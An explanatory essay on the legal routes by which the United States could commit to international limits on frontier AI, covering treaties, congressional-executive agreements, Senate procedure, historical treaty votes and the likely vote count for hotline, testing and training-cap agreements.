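# Treaty or statute: how the United States could bind itself to international limits on frontier AI, and what role the Senate has

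## What would the United States be committing to, and what makes a commitment binding?

The United States makes promises to other countries in several legal forms. The Constitution describes only the treaty in any detail, and it requires two thirds of the senators present to consent. Presidents and Congresses developed the other forms through practice, beginning with a 1792 law that let the postmaster general arrange mail deliveries with foreign post offices. These forms now make up the large majority of the country's agreements. The form determines who in Washington has to agree. It also affects whether other governments can hold the United States to a promise, and how much more lawmaking is needed before that promise binds a private company.

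Promises about artificial intelligence could take any of these forms, and the proposals differ greatly in how much they demand. Two governments might agree only to call each other when an AI system causes trouble. They might instead agree that nobody on their territory will train a model beyond a fixed size, and let each other's inspectors check.

### Frontier AI and how to measure it

Most proposals aim at frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Governments have no settled legal definition of the term. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, expected American and Chinese officials to try to agree on a definition.

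Anyone drafting a limit needs something firmer, and drafters usually choose training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Drafters write the amounts as powers of ten, so 10^24 FLOP is a one followed by twenty-four zeros, and 10^25 is ten times as much.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed proposals from 2023 onward and found that most would regulate models above some level of training compute. Capability tends to rise with compute, and inspectors can find and count the specialised chips because they come from a concentrated supply chain. The European Union and the United States had already set compute thresholds. The EU's AI Act puts models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP in a "systemic risk" class, and President Biden's 2023 executive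 order required developers to report training above 10^26 FLOP. The thresholds proposed for international agreements are mostly lower, from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP.

Compute is an imperfect measure of capability. The link between the two is an observed pattern that could weaken, and better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations. Researchers also disagree about whether to count only a model's initial training or to include later refinement and the computing used to run it. Whoever drafts a limit therefore has to define what counts, and probably has to provide a way to change the number.

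### Three sample agreements

The legal questions are easier to follow with particular agreements in view. Three will serve, and they ask progressively more of the United States.

The hotline agreement is the lightest. Each government promises to notify the other promptly of serious AI incidents, such as a cyberattack by an AI system that its operators cannot stop. The agreement resembles the "bilateral communication channel" that the White House announced after the September 2026 US-China summit (AFP, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026). According to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), the two governments had not yet specified which incidents would justify using that channel or what each side would share. The sample agreement is assumed to specify both. It places duties only on the two governments, not on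 AI companies.

The testing agreement goes further and covers the companies themselves. Its parties adopt the same tests for frontier models and the same audits and reporting rules for developers. Scholefield, Martin and Barten proposed a similar agreement, in which auditors would examine any model above a compute threshold, along with the developer's information security and internal governance. Their proposal would also let an international network of government AI safety institutes pause development if the risks looked unacceptable. The sample testing agreement leaves out that power.

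Even this lighter version would force hard choices, because the tests are immature. The UK's AI Security Institute says evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe. Scholefield and colleagues describe a disagreement among researchers about what to do in the meantime. Righetti wants tests whose results would persuade policymakers that a model is dangerous enough to justify stepping in, while Miotti and Wasil would require developers to supply affirmative evidence of safety. A government would be promising much more on a company's behalf under Miotti and Wasil's approach, because the company would have to wait until it had made its case, rather than carry on until a test went badly.

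The training-cap agreement is the heaviest, and it follows a published draft. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, wrote the draft at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants governments to halt work toward AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task. They conceded that the political will for it did not exist. For legal purposes the draft is useful anyway, because it has articles, definitions and numbers:

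- Developers may conduct training runs below 10^22 FLOP without reporting them or asking anyone's approval.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the government must report the run in advance, with the training code, the data and an estimate of the compute. Inspectors representing the United States and China, physically present at the site, must both approve it in writing.
- Above 10^24 FLOP, training is illegal, apart from exceptions that the agreement's technical body may grant for things like medical technology and safety evaluations.
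- Further training of a model that already exists ("post-training") is illegal above 10^23 FLOP.
- Any cluster with the capacity of more than 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, must sit in a declared facility that is open to physical inspection.

The last limit applies only to clusters larger than 16 chips, so a cluster equivalent to exactly 16 is not covered. Sixteen H100s cost roughly $500,000 in 2025. The drafters estimate that these would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and about two years to reach 10^24, so an owner of unmonitored chips could not reach the prohibited level in a reasonable time. The conference version that Scher and colleagues published in 2026 keeps the two main thresholds and the chip limit, and MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement has the same figures.

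The cap is deliberately low. By MIRI's account, developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 FLOP by 2025, starting with GPT-4, so the ban would apply at less than a tenth of the compute used to train any of them. People could keep using those models but could not lawfully train another at that scale. The drafters set the cap there because, they argue, nobody can predict what a new model will be able to do, and the compute needed for a given capability has been falling about threefold a year. At that rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP two years from now would achieve what takes about 9 × 10^24 today. Because a fixed cap would soon be out of date, the draft lets an international body revise it, under a council that begins with the United States and China.

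Under this draft, a Chinese inspector could refuse an American company permission for a training run in the United States. The hotline agreement has no comparable provision.

### Four forms of commitment

The Treaty Clause in Article II of the Constitution lets the president make treaties with the Senate's "Advice and Consent", but only if at least two thirds of the senators who are present agree. No other provision deals specifically with how the federal government makes international agreements, although Article I suggests that treaties are not the only kind. It bars states from entering any "Treaty, Alliance, or Confederation" but lets them make an "Agreement or Compact" with a foreign power if Congress consents.

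The federal government has used four main forms.

| Form | Who must approve it in the United States | Binding under international law? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | The president, with the consent of two thirds of the senators present | Yes | Chemical Weapons Convention |
| Congressional-executive agreement | The president, with authority from both houses of Congress through ordinary legislation, before or after the negotiations | Yes | United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement on trade |
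| Sole executive agreement | The president alone, using powers that the Constitution gives the office | Yes | 1973 agreement ending US participation in the Vietnam War |
| Non-binding commitment | The president or executive officials | No | 1975 Helsinki Accords |

The president can also make an executive agreement under an earlier treaty, with authority that comes from the Senate's consent to that treaty. *International Law and Agreements* (Mulligan 2023), a guide for members of Congress, describes all of these types of agreement and notes that commentators estimate executive agreements of every type make up more than 90 percent of US international agreements.

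The shift from treaties to executive agreements happened gradually. A draft chapter prepared for the American Law Institute's 2026 meeting, and posted on its site The ALI Adviser, cites a count of 60 treaties and 27 executive agreements in the Constitution's first fifty years, compared with 702 treaties and 11,698 executive agreements between 1939 and 1989. Those figures can mislead, because few of the later agreements rested on the president's authority alone. In a study of the years 1946 to 1972, about 88 percent of agreements drew at least part of their authority from a statute, and only 5.5 percent relied solely on presidential power.

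In American constitutional law, a "treaty" is an agreement that the Senate has consented to, while in international law it is any binding agreement between states, whatever they call it and however each of them approved it. China would have the same legal claim on the United States under a training cap whether Congress had approved it by statute or the Senate had consented to it. The word "agreement" in the title of MIRI's paper leaves open which American procedure would apply.

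A commitment is non-binding if the governments did not intend it to be legally binding, which lawyers infer from the wording, the form of the document and how specific its promises are. Non-binding commitments can still be important. *International Commitments* (2026), from the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, gives a recent example of each kind. In March 2025 the United States used a non-binding instrument to arrange the transfer of people from the United States to El Salvador, and in April 2025 it used a binding agreement to set up its reconstruction investment fund with Ukraine.

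In the United States, the president ratifies treaties. Ratification is the formal act by which a country declares itself bound, and the Senate's vote, called advice and consent, permits the president to perform it. News reports often say that the Senate "ratifies" treaties, partly because senators vote on a "resolution of ratification". The Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026) explains that this resolution empowers the president to ratify. Arthur Rynearson, who drafted the Senate's treaty conditions, also distinguishes consent from ratification in the U.S. Senate's *Arthur J. Rynearson on the Senate in the Treaty-Making Process*. He says that the president needs the Senate's consent but may still decide not to ratify after receiving it. A president could therefore win the vote on an AI treaty and then decide not to ratify it, leaving the United States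 with no obligation under it.

### Bound abroad, without a law at home

Ratifying a treaty obligates the United States to other governments, but American courts often cannot enforce that obligation against anyone.

Under the training cap in the MIRI draft, each country agrees to conduct no training above the thresholds itself, and "to not permit any entity within its jurisdiction" to do so. Each government makes this promise to the other governments. If the United States had ratified this text and a company in Texas then trained a model with 10^25 FLOP, the United States would be in breach. China could protest, start the agreement's dispute procedure and press for sanctions. A federal prosecutor, however, would need an American law that the company had broken. If Congress had passed none, and no existing statute applied, the company could keep its model.

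This gap exists because two legal systems apply. International law treats the United States as a single party that has given its consent, and the lack of a domestic statute generally does not excuse noncompliance. Domestically, the Constitution divides the power to make law, and Congress writes the statutes, so a president's promise that certain conduct will stop is not itself a law against it.

The Constitution makes some treaties enforceable as domestic law. The Supremacy Clause, in Article VI, places treaties alongside the Constitution and federal statutes as "the supreme Law of the Land". Courts apply a treaty provision directly only if it is self-executing, meaning that it can operate as law without a further statute, although a plain reading of the clause would make every treaty domestic law at once. According to Mulligan, a self-executing treaty ranks equal to a federal statute, above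 state law and below the Constitution, while a provision that is not self-executing binds the United States internationally but creates no rights or duties that U.S. courts will enforce.

Congress has to pass implementing legislation for provisions of the second kind. It passed an act in 1998 to implement the ban on chemical weapons, after the United States had ratified it, and it amended the Clean Air Act after the country ratified the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals. Scher and colleagues cite both as precedents for applying their agreement, including its training cap, to American companies, so they expect much of its domestic effect to depend on legislation.

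The gap matters more when developers, rather than officials, have to act. The president could carry out the hotline agreement with existing officials and a secure line, so it would matter little that no court could enforce it. But the testing agreement depends on developers opening their models and records to auditors, and the training cap requires them to forgo the training runs their business depends on. Conversely, Congress could limit training by statute without promising other countries anything. American companies would then be bound, but the United States would remain free under international law to repeal the limit at any time.

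### When the president and Congress pull apart

Three of the four forms bypass the two-thirds vote, so much of the argument over them is about how far a president can act without Congress, or against it. Lawyers usually start from Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer, the steel seizure case.

In 1952, during the Korean War, the steelworkers' union announced a strike. President Truman feared that a stoppage would endanger the war effort, so he ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize and run the steel mills. Truman could instead have sought an order under the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 to keep the workers on the job for eighty days, but Congress had passed that law over his veto and, according to Teaching American History, people saw it as hostile to labour. The steel companies sued, and in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* the Supreme Court ruled six to three that neither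 the Constitution nor any statute gave Truman authority for the seizure.

Later courts have relied less on the majority's opinion than on a separate one by Justice Robert Jackson, who agreed with the result. Jackson thought that a president's powers are not fixed and "fluctuate" with the position Congress has taken. He described three situations, now known as the Youngstown categories:

- When Congress has authorised the action, expressly or by implication, the president's authority is at its greatest, because it combines the president's own powers with those that Congress can delegate.
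- When Congress has been silent, the president acts in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight", where the two branches may share authority and the outcome is uncertain.
- When the president acts against the expressed or implied will of Congress, authority is at its "lowest ebb", and the action stands only if the Constitution gives the president a power over the subject that Congress cannot override.

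Jackson placed the seizure in the last of these, according to the Robert H. Jackson Center's *Supreme Court Opinions October Term 1951*. Congress had passed laws on how the government should handle such disputes, and Truman had used a different method.

The same AI agreement could fall under any of the three headings, depending on what Congress had already done. If a statute told the president to negotiate common testing rules with other countries, the president's authority to make a testing agreement within its terms would be at its strongest. If no statute addressed the subject, a president who signed the agreement alone would be relying on the office's own powers over diplomacy, and a challenger would question whether those powers cover auditing private firms. If Congress had prohibited such an agreement, the president would need to show that the matter belonged exclusively to the presidency.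 That would be easier to argue for a promise to answer calls from other governments than for a limit on what companies may build.

Truman's order was a domestic act, and Mulligan points out that it remains unsettled how the Supreme Court would treat an international agreement that Congress opposed. The justices have nonetheless used Jackson's opinion in foreign affairs, and a president can win even when acting against the will of Congress. In *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), the Court struck down part of a statute because it intruded on the president's exclusive power to recognise foreign states.

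## How does the Senate approve a treaty, and could an AI treaty get two thirds?

To join the training-cap agreement by treaty, a president would need 67 votes if all 100 senators took part. Thirty-four senators could block it, even if the president and the House of Representatives supported it. The two-thirds rule counts only senators who are present, so if 97 voted, 65 votes would be enough.

### From negotiation to ratification

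The president's officials negotiate treaties. George Washington at first tried to involve the Senate earlier in the process. In August 1789 he went to the chamber in person to ask for its advice and consent, but the senators referred the matter to a committee instead of answering. One senator wrote in his journal that Washington was "in a violent fret". According to the law professor Michael Ramsey's account in the Heritage Foundation's *The Treaty Clause*, Washington never went back for that purpose. Later presidents have negotiated first and asked for consent afterwards, though they often ask senators for their views during negotiations.

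Next the president or an envoy signs the text, but the treaty's main obligations do not yet apply. Under customary international law, the unwritten rules that states accept as binding, a country that has signed should still avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose while it decides whether to ratify. If a president signed a treaty capping AI training and American companies then rushed to finish enormous training runs before the Senate voted, other governments would have grounds to complain.

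The president then sends the treaty to the Senate, usually with the State Department's explanation of each article. Senate rules require members to keep a treaty secret until the Senate lifts the "injunction of secrecy." According to the Congressional Research Service, it typically does so by unanimous consent when it refers the treaty to committee. Senator John Thune asked for that consent in January 2025 for the treaty numbered 119-1.

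Treaties go to the Foreign Relations Committee, whatever their subject. It can hold hearings and recommend approval, attaching a draft resolution for the full Senate to vote on. It can also take no action, because it has no deadline.

If the committee reports the treaty, the Senate takes it up in executive session, the mode it uses for treaties and nominations. Senators may first amend the treaty's text, although the other government then has to accept the change. They then consider the resolution of ratification and any conditions they want to attach. According to the volume of Senate precedents published by the Government Publishing Office, a simple majority decides all amendments and other motions, but the final vote on the resolution and a motion to postpone the treaty indefinitely each require two thirds.

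Opponents can use that difference to block a treaty, because a bare majority can add terms that drive away some of the treaty's supporters or that the other government will refuse. If the resolution still passes, the president may sign an instrument of ratification, and the treaty takes effect once the parties have exchanged these instruments or enough countries have deposited theirs.

Many treaties never reach a vote. Unlike a bill, a treaty does not expire when a two-year Congress ends. It stays before the Senate until senators act on it or send it back, though the committee starts its work again in each new Congress. The Senate has occasionally cleared the backlog by returning numerous treaties to the executive branch, and GPO's volume records that it did so in 1937, 1947 and 1952, with some treaties dating from as early as 1910. A labour convention on freedom of association has waited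 since 1949. The full Senate has never voted on the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which it received in 1994, although the committee recommended approval in 2004 and 2007.

Delay would weaken an AI treaty more than most other treaties. Algorithms keep improving, so a fixed cap on training would permit more capable models each year the treaty spent in committee.

### Why two thirds, and why the House has no vote

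The two-thirds rule grew out of a dispute over the Mississippi. Under the Articles of Confederation, the country's first constitution, a treaty needed the assent of nine of the thirteen states. In the mid-1780s Spain offered favourable trade terms if the United States gave up its demands for access to the river through Spanish-held New Orleans. The northern states stood to gain most from the trade and cared little about New Orleans. They had a majority in Congress but not nine votes, so the southern states were able to block the deal. According to the Heritage Foundation, many people in the North also came to think that the nine-state rule had prevented an unwise treaty.

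At the Constitutional Convention of 1787, early drafts gave the treaty power to the Senate alone. James Madison objected on August 23 that the Senate represented only the states and that the president should have a part. A committee produced nearly the final wording in September. James Wilson of Pennsylvania then moved to add the House, but lost by ten state delegations to one after Roger Sherman of Connecticut argued that treaties needed secrecy and that the smaller Senate could "be safely trusted" with them. Wilson also complained that a two-thirds rule would let a minority control the majority. That objection had more support, and a motion to let a majority of all senators approve treaties failed by only six to five.

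John Jay, who had conducted the talks with Spain, defended the arrangement in Federalist 64, a newspaper essay supporting the new Constitution. He argued that negotiators sometimes need secrecy and speed, and that some foreign informants would trust a president but not a large assembly. He added that senators served six years, which gave them time to learn the business, while the House could turn over every two. Some critics disliked having a law that Congress could not simply undo. Jay answered that a treaty is a bargain, and no country would make one that bound it absolutely but let the United States quit at will.

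In Federalist 75, Alexander Hamilton explained why the president and the Senate should share the treaty power. A treaty seemed partly executive, because it is a contract with another country, and partly legislative, because it becomes law at home. He thought it unsafe to leave the power to a president alone, since someone who would soon return to private life might betray the country for money. He thought the House too large and too changeable to share it. He also defended requiring two thirds of the senators present rather than of all senators, because otherwise a few members could block a treaty by staying away. Opponents of the Constitution, especially in Virginia, found this too lax and wanted two thirds of the whole Senate or three quarters of those present.

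The best argument for the two-thirds requirement is that treaties are harder to undo than statutes, which Congress can repeal, because a treaty binds the country to other governments. The requirement also protects a region or industry that would bear most of the cost of a deal. A training cap would be such a deal, because its direct costs would fall on a few companies and the places where they build.

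Critics have objected ever since that the rule gives too much power to too few. The Senate's rejection of the Treaty of Versailles gave them a disastrous example to cite. In May 1945 the House voted 288 to 88 for a constitutional amendment that would have let majorities of both houses approve treaties, but the Senate did not take it up. The population imbalance among states has also become extreme. At the 2020 census the 17 least populous states had about 7 percent of the country's residents, and their 34 senators would be enough to defeat a treaty, though these states range politically from Vermont to Wyoming and rarely vote as a bloc.

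Some of the founders' reasons for leaving out the House have weakened too. Senators now debate treaties whose full text anyone can read. And if a treaty needs implementing legislation, as a training cap probably would, the House still has to vote on that legislation later.

### Consent with strings attached

The Senate can approve a treaty, reject it or approve it with conditions, as the National Archives' *Locating Information on Historical Treaties in U.S. Senate Records* notes. Most of the bargaining over a contested treaty concerns these additions, which have four usual names:

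- A reservation changes or excludes the legal effect of one of the treaty's provisions for the United States. Other parties may have to accept it.
- An understanding sets out how the United States interprets a provision, without claiming to change it.
- A declaration states a position or policy, for example that the treaty is not self-executing.
- A condition requires something of the president, such as a report or a certification.

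The label senators give a condition does not determine its legal effect. If they call it an understanding but it changes the United States' obligations under the treaty, other governments may treat it as a reservation.

New START shows how the additions work. In this 2010 treaty, the United States and Russia each agreed to deploy no more than 1,550 strategic nuclear warheads. They also acknowledged in the preamble that offensive weapons and missile defences are related. Russia said it might withdraw if American defences grew enough to threaten its forces. Several Republican senators feared the treaty would indirectly limit missile defence.

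Senator John McCain proposed to delete the passage from the preamble. That would have changed the text, so the president would have had to reopen negotiations with Moscow. The Senate voted the amendment down, 37 to 59. Senators dealt with the same worry through an understanding in the resolution of ratification, where they stated that the treaty put no limits on missile defences beyond one narrow article, which barred both sides from placing interceptors in launchers built for long-range missiles. Any further limit, including one agreed in the joint US-Russian commission that oversaw the treaty, would be an amendment and need the Senate's consent. President Obama had to include this understanding in the instrument of ratification, so Russia received formal notice of it.

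A different kind of condition in the same resolution required Obama to certify, before the treaty took effect, that the United States would seek talks with Russia on shorter-range nuclear weapons within a year. This condition placed no obligation on Russia. Senators demanded it from the president in exchange for their votes.

Senators considering a training cap could use both devices. An understanding modeled on New START's could require that if the agreement's international body lowered a compute threshold, the change come back to the Senate. Senators could also draw on older resolutions. The Senate has declared that significant arms limits should come to it as treaties, and its resolution on the Chemical Weapons Convention required search warrants for some inspections.

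### The voting record

The votes below include the best-known defeats and several approvals. The fourth column gives two thirds of the senators who voted for or against.

| Treaty | Date of vote | For and against | Votes needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Versailles, with reservations | March 1920 | 49–35 | 56 | Rejected |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty | May 1988 | 93–5 | 66 | Approved |
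| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | October 1999 | 48–51 | 66 | Rejected |
| New START | December 2010 | 71–26 | 65 | Approved |
| Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities | December 2012 | 61–38 | 66 | Rejected |
| Kigali Amendment on refrigerant gases | September 2022 | 69–27 | 64 | Approved |
| Tax treaty with Chile | June 2023 | 95–2 | 65 | Approved |

The Treaty of Versailles failed although most senators would have accepted some version of it. In November 1919 the Senate voted on two versions. The one with reservations drawn up under Henry Cabot Lodge, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, lost 39 to 55, and the one without them lost 38 to 53. President Wilson urged Democrats to vote against Lodge's version, and in March 1920 enough of them followed him to leave that version seven votes short of two thirds.

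A training cap would set off a debate like the one over the test ban. Opponents of the test ban argued in 1999 that monitors could not reliably detect small underground explosions, and that the United States might someday need to test to maintain its ageing arsenal. Opponents of a training cap could similarly argue that monitors could not reliably detect hidden chips, and that the United States could lose its lead in AI under the cap.

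A modest treaty can also fail. The disability convention drew on existing American law, and its supporters said it would require little or no domestic change. Opponents raised fears about national sovereignty and parents' right to home-school, and the convention fell five votes short of two thirds.

The Kigali Amendment, which phases down a class of powerful greenhouse gases, won more Senate votes than an environmental agreement might be expected to win. Congress had already ordered the same phase-down in a 2020 statute, with the support of American manufacturers, so senators who voted for the amendment were committing the country to what companies already had to do at home. New START and the 1988 missile treaty suggest that Republican presidents may find it easier to win votes from the other party. Obama, a Democrat, got 13 Republican votes for New START after months of effort, while Reagan,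 a Republican, lost only five senators on the missile treaty in a chamber that Democrats controlled.

Such votes have become uncommon. According to the American Law Institute's draft, the United States made about 14 treaties a year between 1939 and 1989. In 2019 the Senate consented to North Macedonia's entry into NATO and to four protocols amending tax treaties. In 2022 it approved the entry of Finland and Sweden into NATO, by 95 to 1, and also approved the Kigali Amendment. In 2023 it approved the Chile treaty, thirteen years after the two governments had signed it. American tax law had changed since the signing, so the approval came with two reservations that Chile had to accept. This record is one reason presidents look for other routes.

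### Counting votes for an AI treaty

Republicans hold the outgoing Senate by 53 seats to 47 (CBS News, *Democrats win majority in the Senate, flipping control of upper chamber*, 2026). The new Senate, which meets in January 2027, will have 56 seats on the Democratic side and 44 on the Republican, CBS News reported after the last race (*Peltola wins Alaska 2026 Senate election*, 2026). Two of the 56 senators caucus with the Democrats but don't belong to the party, according to an Associated Press count cited in *Mary Peltola wins Alaska Senate election in final Democratic flip* (Hanson, 2026).

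If all 100 senators voted and the whole Democratic side supported an AI treaty, it would still need 11 Republican votes. New START passed with 13, so that is possible. But 34 of the 44 Republicans could defeat the treaty without any Democrats, and each Democratic defection would require another Republican vote. The new majority gets control of the committees and the floor schedule, so Democratic leaders could make sure a treaty came to a vote.

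The clearest sign of support so far is a letter that 17 senators, all Democrats, sent President Trump on September 23, 2026, the day before his Washington summit with Chinese leader Xi Jinping. In the letter, led by Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, they asked Trump to pursue a formal agreement with China on how companies develop, test and use frontier models. IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026) reports that they also asked him to consider a mutual pause in development. They wanted technical means of checking compliance and cited US-Soviet nuclear agreements as evidence that rivals can verify a deal. They added that Congress and the companies should keep strengthening safeguards at home in the meantime.

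Much of this matches the testing agreement, and a mutual pause would go at least as far as the training cap. But the signers asked for a negotiation. The passages quoted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping* mention "an agreement", guardrails and standards, but don't promise any votes. A "formal agreement" could be a treaty or either of the binding executive forms. A senator who wants talks could still dislike the resulting agreement. Even if all 17 voted yes, a treaty would need 50 more votes.

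Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, has gone further by calling on Trump and Xi to negotiate a treaty that would pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, according to the Hindustan Times' *Hit brakes, ban superintelligence*.

Other Democrats are more doubtful. When the administration announced plans for AI talks after Trump's visit to Beijing in May, Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut told Semafor that he did not think China was clearly trustworthy and expected it to use the talks to steal intellectual property. Andy Kim of New Jersey, a former diplomat, was open to talks but wanted details. In their *Statement on Trump-Xi Summit*, ten Democrats on the Foreign Relations Committee said that dialogue with China was important but that Trump had achieved nothing for Americans at the Beijing summit. Some of them might hesitate to support any treaty he negotiated.

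Many Democrats also want to keep advanced chips away from China, and they see no conflict between that and an agreement. According to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026), Elizabeth Warren signed the Van Hollen letter and, on the same day, joined the Democratic leader Chuck Schumer in demanding tighter export controls, which she said Congress should set by legislation. In November, Van Hollen and eight colleagues pressed Trump to confront Xi over technology and semiconductor exports, according to Yeni Şafak's *Nine Democratic senators urge Trump to confront Xi, Putin at APEC*.

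The parties do work together on exports. Republican Tom Cotton has a bipartisan bill that would require location tracking on advanced chips. He also co-sponsored a resolution by Democrat Chris Coons on preserving American "primacy" in AI (Roll Call, *Senate measure would support limits on AI chip sales to China*, 2025). Chip tracking could one day help inspectors verify a training cap, but the senators behind these measures want it to keep the United States ahead.

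Among Republicans, James Lankford of Oklahoma has come closest to endorsing a deal. He told Semafor that the United States and China needed to discuss parameters "just so there is some kind of international agreement". Steve Daines of Montana praised the September summit but said the United States had to keep leading in AI, according to IANS's *Trump-Xi summit triggers US Senate clash*. Neither has endorsed a limit on American AI training.

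Senator Jim Banks of Indiana has set out the Republican objection most fully, in a letter to cabinet officials reproduced in his office's *Senator Banks Calls for Strong AI Oversight* (2026). He takes the dangers seriously, including the possibility that people will lose control of powerful systems, but he rejects arms-control agreements with China because he believes that Beijing would cheat and that AI would be harder to monitor than warheads. He proposes that the United States discuss a reciprocal step only if it would be worth taking alone, even knowing that China might cheat.

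The hotline agreement could pass that test, since American officials would want to hear about dangerous incidents in any case. Parts of the testing agreement might pass too, because Banks asks in the same letter whether the government should require companies to hand over models and test results. The training cap would fail, because Banks writes that America must be first to build AI systems that outperform people at AI research, and a country that stopped at 10^24 FLOP would be giving up that goal.

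The president is an obstacle before any senator votes, because only he can submit a treaty. A day before the senators sent their letter, Trump told the UN General Assembly that he would not stifle the growth of a technology he expected to be bigger than the Industrial Revolution, according to Enikos' *Politico*, a Greek account of the letter. If he changed his mind, a treaty could gain votes, because Republican senators would find it easier to support a limit from a president of their own party, as they did in 1988. The Democratic side already has 56 votes if it holds together, but nothing Republican senators have said publicly so far suggests that 11 of them would vote for a training cap.

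A testing treaty has a more plausible path, but the Kigali vote suggests it would first need a domestic law that already imposed the same duties on American companies. The Senate has not yet passed such a law. Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were working on an AI safety bill in September, but Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that their talks had reached a standstill. The hotline agreement would probably face the least opposition of the three, but a president has little reason to spend months seeking 67 votes for a promise that executive officials can carry out themselves.

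## Could ordinary majorities of both houses approve an AI agreement instead?

Congress can authorise an international agreement by passing an ordinary law, which does not need a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Such a congressional-executive agreement binds the United States internationally as a treaty does. Scholars disagree about whether it can replace a treaty on every subject, but presidents have used it for trade, nuclear power and limits on nuclear missiles.

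### Approval in advance and approval afterwards

The oldest example is the postal act of 1792, in which Congress let the postmaster general "make arrangements with the postmasters in any foreign country" to exchange letters and packets. The first such arrangement, with Britain for the Canadian mail, seems to date from later that year, according to The ALI Adviser. Congress did not vote on its text, because it had already approved all such arrangements in the act.

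Congress extended this kind of advance approval to tariffs in 1890. At first nobody treated the resulting deals as binding, since either side could change its tariffs when it liked. But under the Reciprocal Trade Agreements Act of 1934, Franklin Roosevelt's administration made binding agreements to cut tariffs without sending any of them to the Senate.

The other method, in which both houses vote on a text the president has already negotiated, came into regular use at the end of the Second World War. It could be used to approve an agreement that had failed as a treaty. The Senate had refused consent to a treaty with Canada on the St Lawrence Seaway, but in 1954 Congress approved the project by statute. Congress can also combine the two methods by authorising talks in advance and keeping a vote on the result, as the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part II)* (2023)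 explains.

Congress approves agreements in advance far more often than afterwards. Hathaway (2009), in *Presidential Power over International Law*, estimated that advance approval accounted for about 80 percent of the country's binding international commitments. Most of these cover routine subjects like military supplies, food aid and scientific exchange. Approval afterwards is even rarer than the Senate treaty, according to Just Security's *Executive Agreements*, and Congress uses it mainly for trade.

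### What the votes would take

A statute needs a majority in each house and the president's signature, as does a joint resolution, which has the same legal force. But senators who oppose a bill can usually prolong debate on it indefinitely, and ending the debate takes 60 votes. A contested bill therefore needs 60 votes in the Senate in practice, unless Congress has already passed a statute that limits debate on bills of that kind.

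The table applies these rules to the Senate that meets in January 2027, with 56 members on the Democratic side, and assumes that all 100 senators vote.

| Route | House | Senate | Republican senators needed if the Democratic side is united |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | No vote | 67 | 11 |
| Ordinary bill or joint resolution | Majority | 60 to end debate, then a majority | 4 |
| Bill with a statutory limit on debate | Majority | Majority | None |

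Absences lower the number of votes needed to approve a treaty, which is two-thirds of the senators present, but not the 60 votes needed to end debate on a bill. The two thresholds are equal when 90 senators are present.

Several trade agreements have passed the Senate as bills without the two-thirds vote that a treaty needs. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Votes on Free Trade Agreements and Trade Promotion Authority* (2024) lists the final votes on each agreement since 1985. The Senate passed the bill for the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) by 61 to 38 in 1993, five votes short of two thirds. It passed the bill for an agreement with Oman by 62 to 32, one vote short. The bill for the Central American agreement (CAFTA-DR) needed only a majority and got 55 votes, but its opponents could have blocked it with a filibuster if a statute had not limited debate.

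In exchange, the president needs a majority in the House, which on trade has usually been harder to win than the Senate. On eleven of the twelve free trade agreements in the same list that had recorded final votes in both houses, a smaller share of members voted in favour in the House than in the Senate, although the difference was negligible for the 1988 agreement with Canada. CAFTA-DR passed the House by 217 to 215, so one member could have defeated it by switching sides. House leaders can also keep a bill off the floor, and a bill that has not passed, unlike a treaty, expires at the end of each Congress.

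The hotline agreement needs no new domestic law, so requiring House approval would add an obstacle. But the testing agreement and the training cap would probably need legislation whichever route the president used. The treaty route would require the votes of 67 senators and then a separate bill passed by both houses. With a congressional-executive agreement, one bill can approve the text and write its rules into American law.

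Congress still can't make an agreement without the president, who has to negotiate it and can veto the bill. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of both houses, which is harder than approving a treaty. A president who could find 67 senators might prefer a treaty because it would probably last longer. Nyarko (2019), in *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, found that treaties have lasted longer than congressional-executive agreements.

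### Fast track, as used for trade

By the 1970s trade negotiators were bargaining over health standards and customs procedures as well as tariffs, so their agreements required changes in American law that a president could not make alone. Other governments had reason to hold back their best offers if Congress could later rewrite the deal. In the Trade Act of 1974, Congress agreed to vote on trade agreements promptly and without amendments if the president pursued its objectives and kept it informed. This procedure became known as fast track, and its formal name is now trade promotion authority.

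In the most recent version, from 2015, Congress first listed its negotiating objectives in the statute. The president had to notify Congress 90 days before opening talks, consult its committees during the talks, give another 90 days' notice before signing, and publish the text at least 60 days before signing. The committees then usually held a "mock markup", a rehearsal in which members suggested changes to the draft bill to carry out the agreement. The president did not have to accept these changes.

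Once the president submitted the final bill, congressional leaders had to introduce it, and a committee that missed its deadline lost control of the bill. Each house could debate it for at most 20 hours before voting yes or no, and the whole process could take no more than 90 days on which Congress was in session. The Congressional Research Service's *Trade Promotion Authority (TPA)* (2022) notes that Congress has eventually approved every agreement that a president submitted this way.

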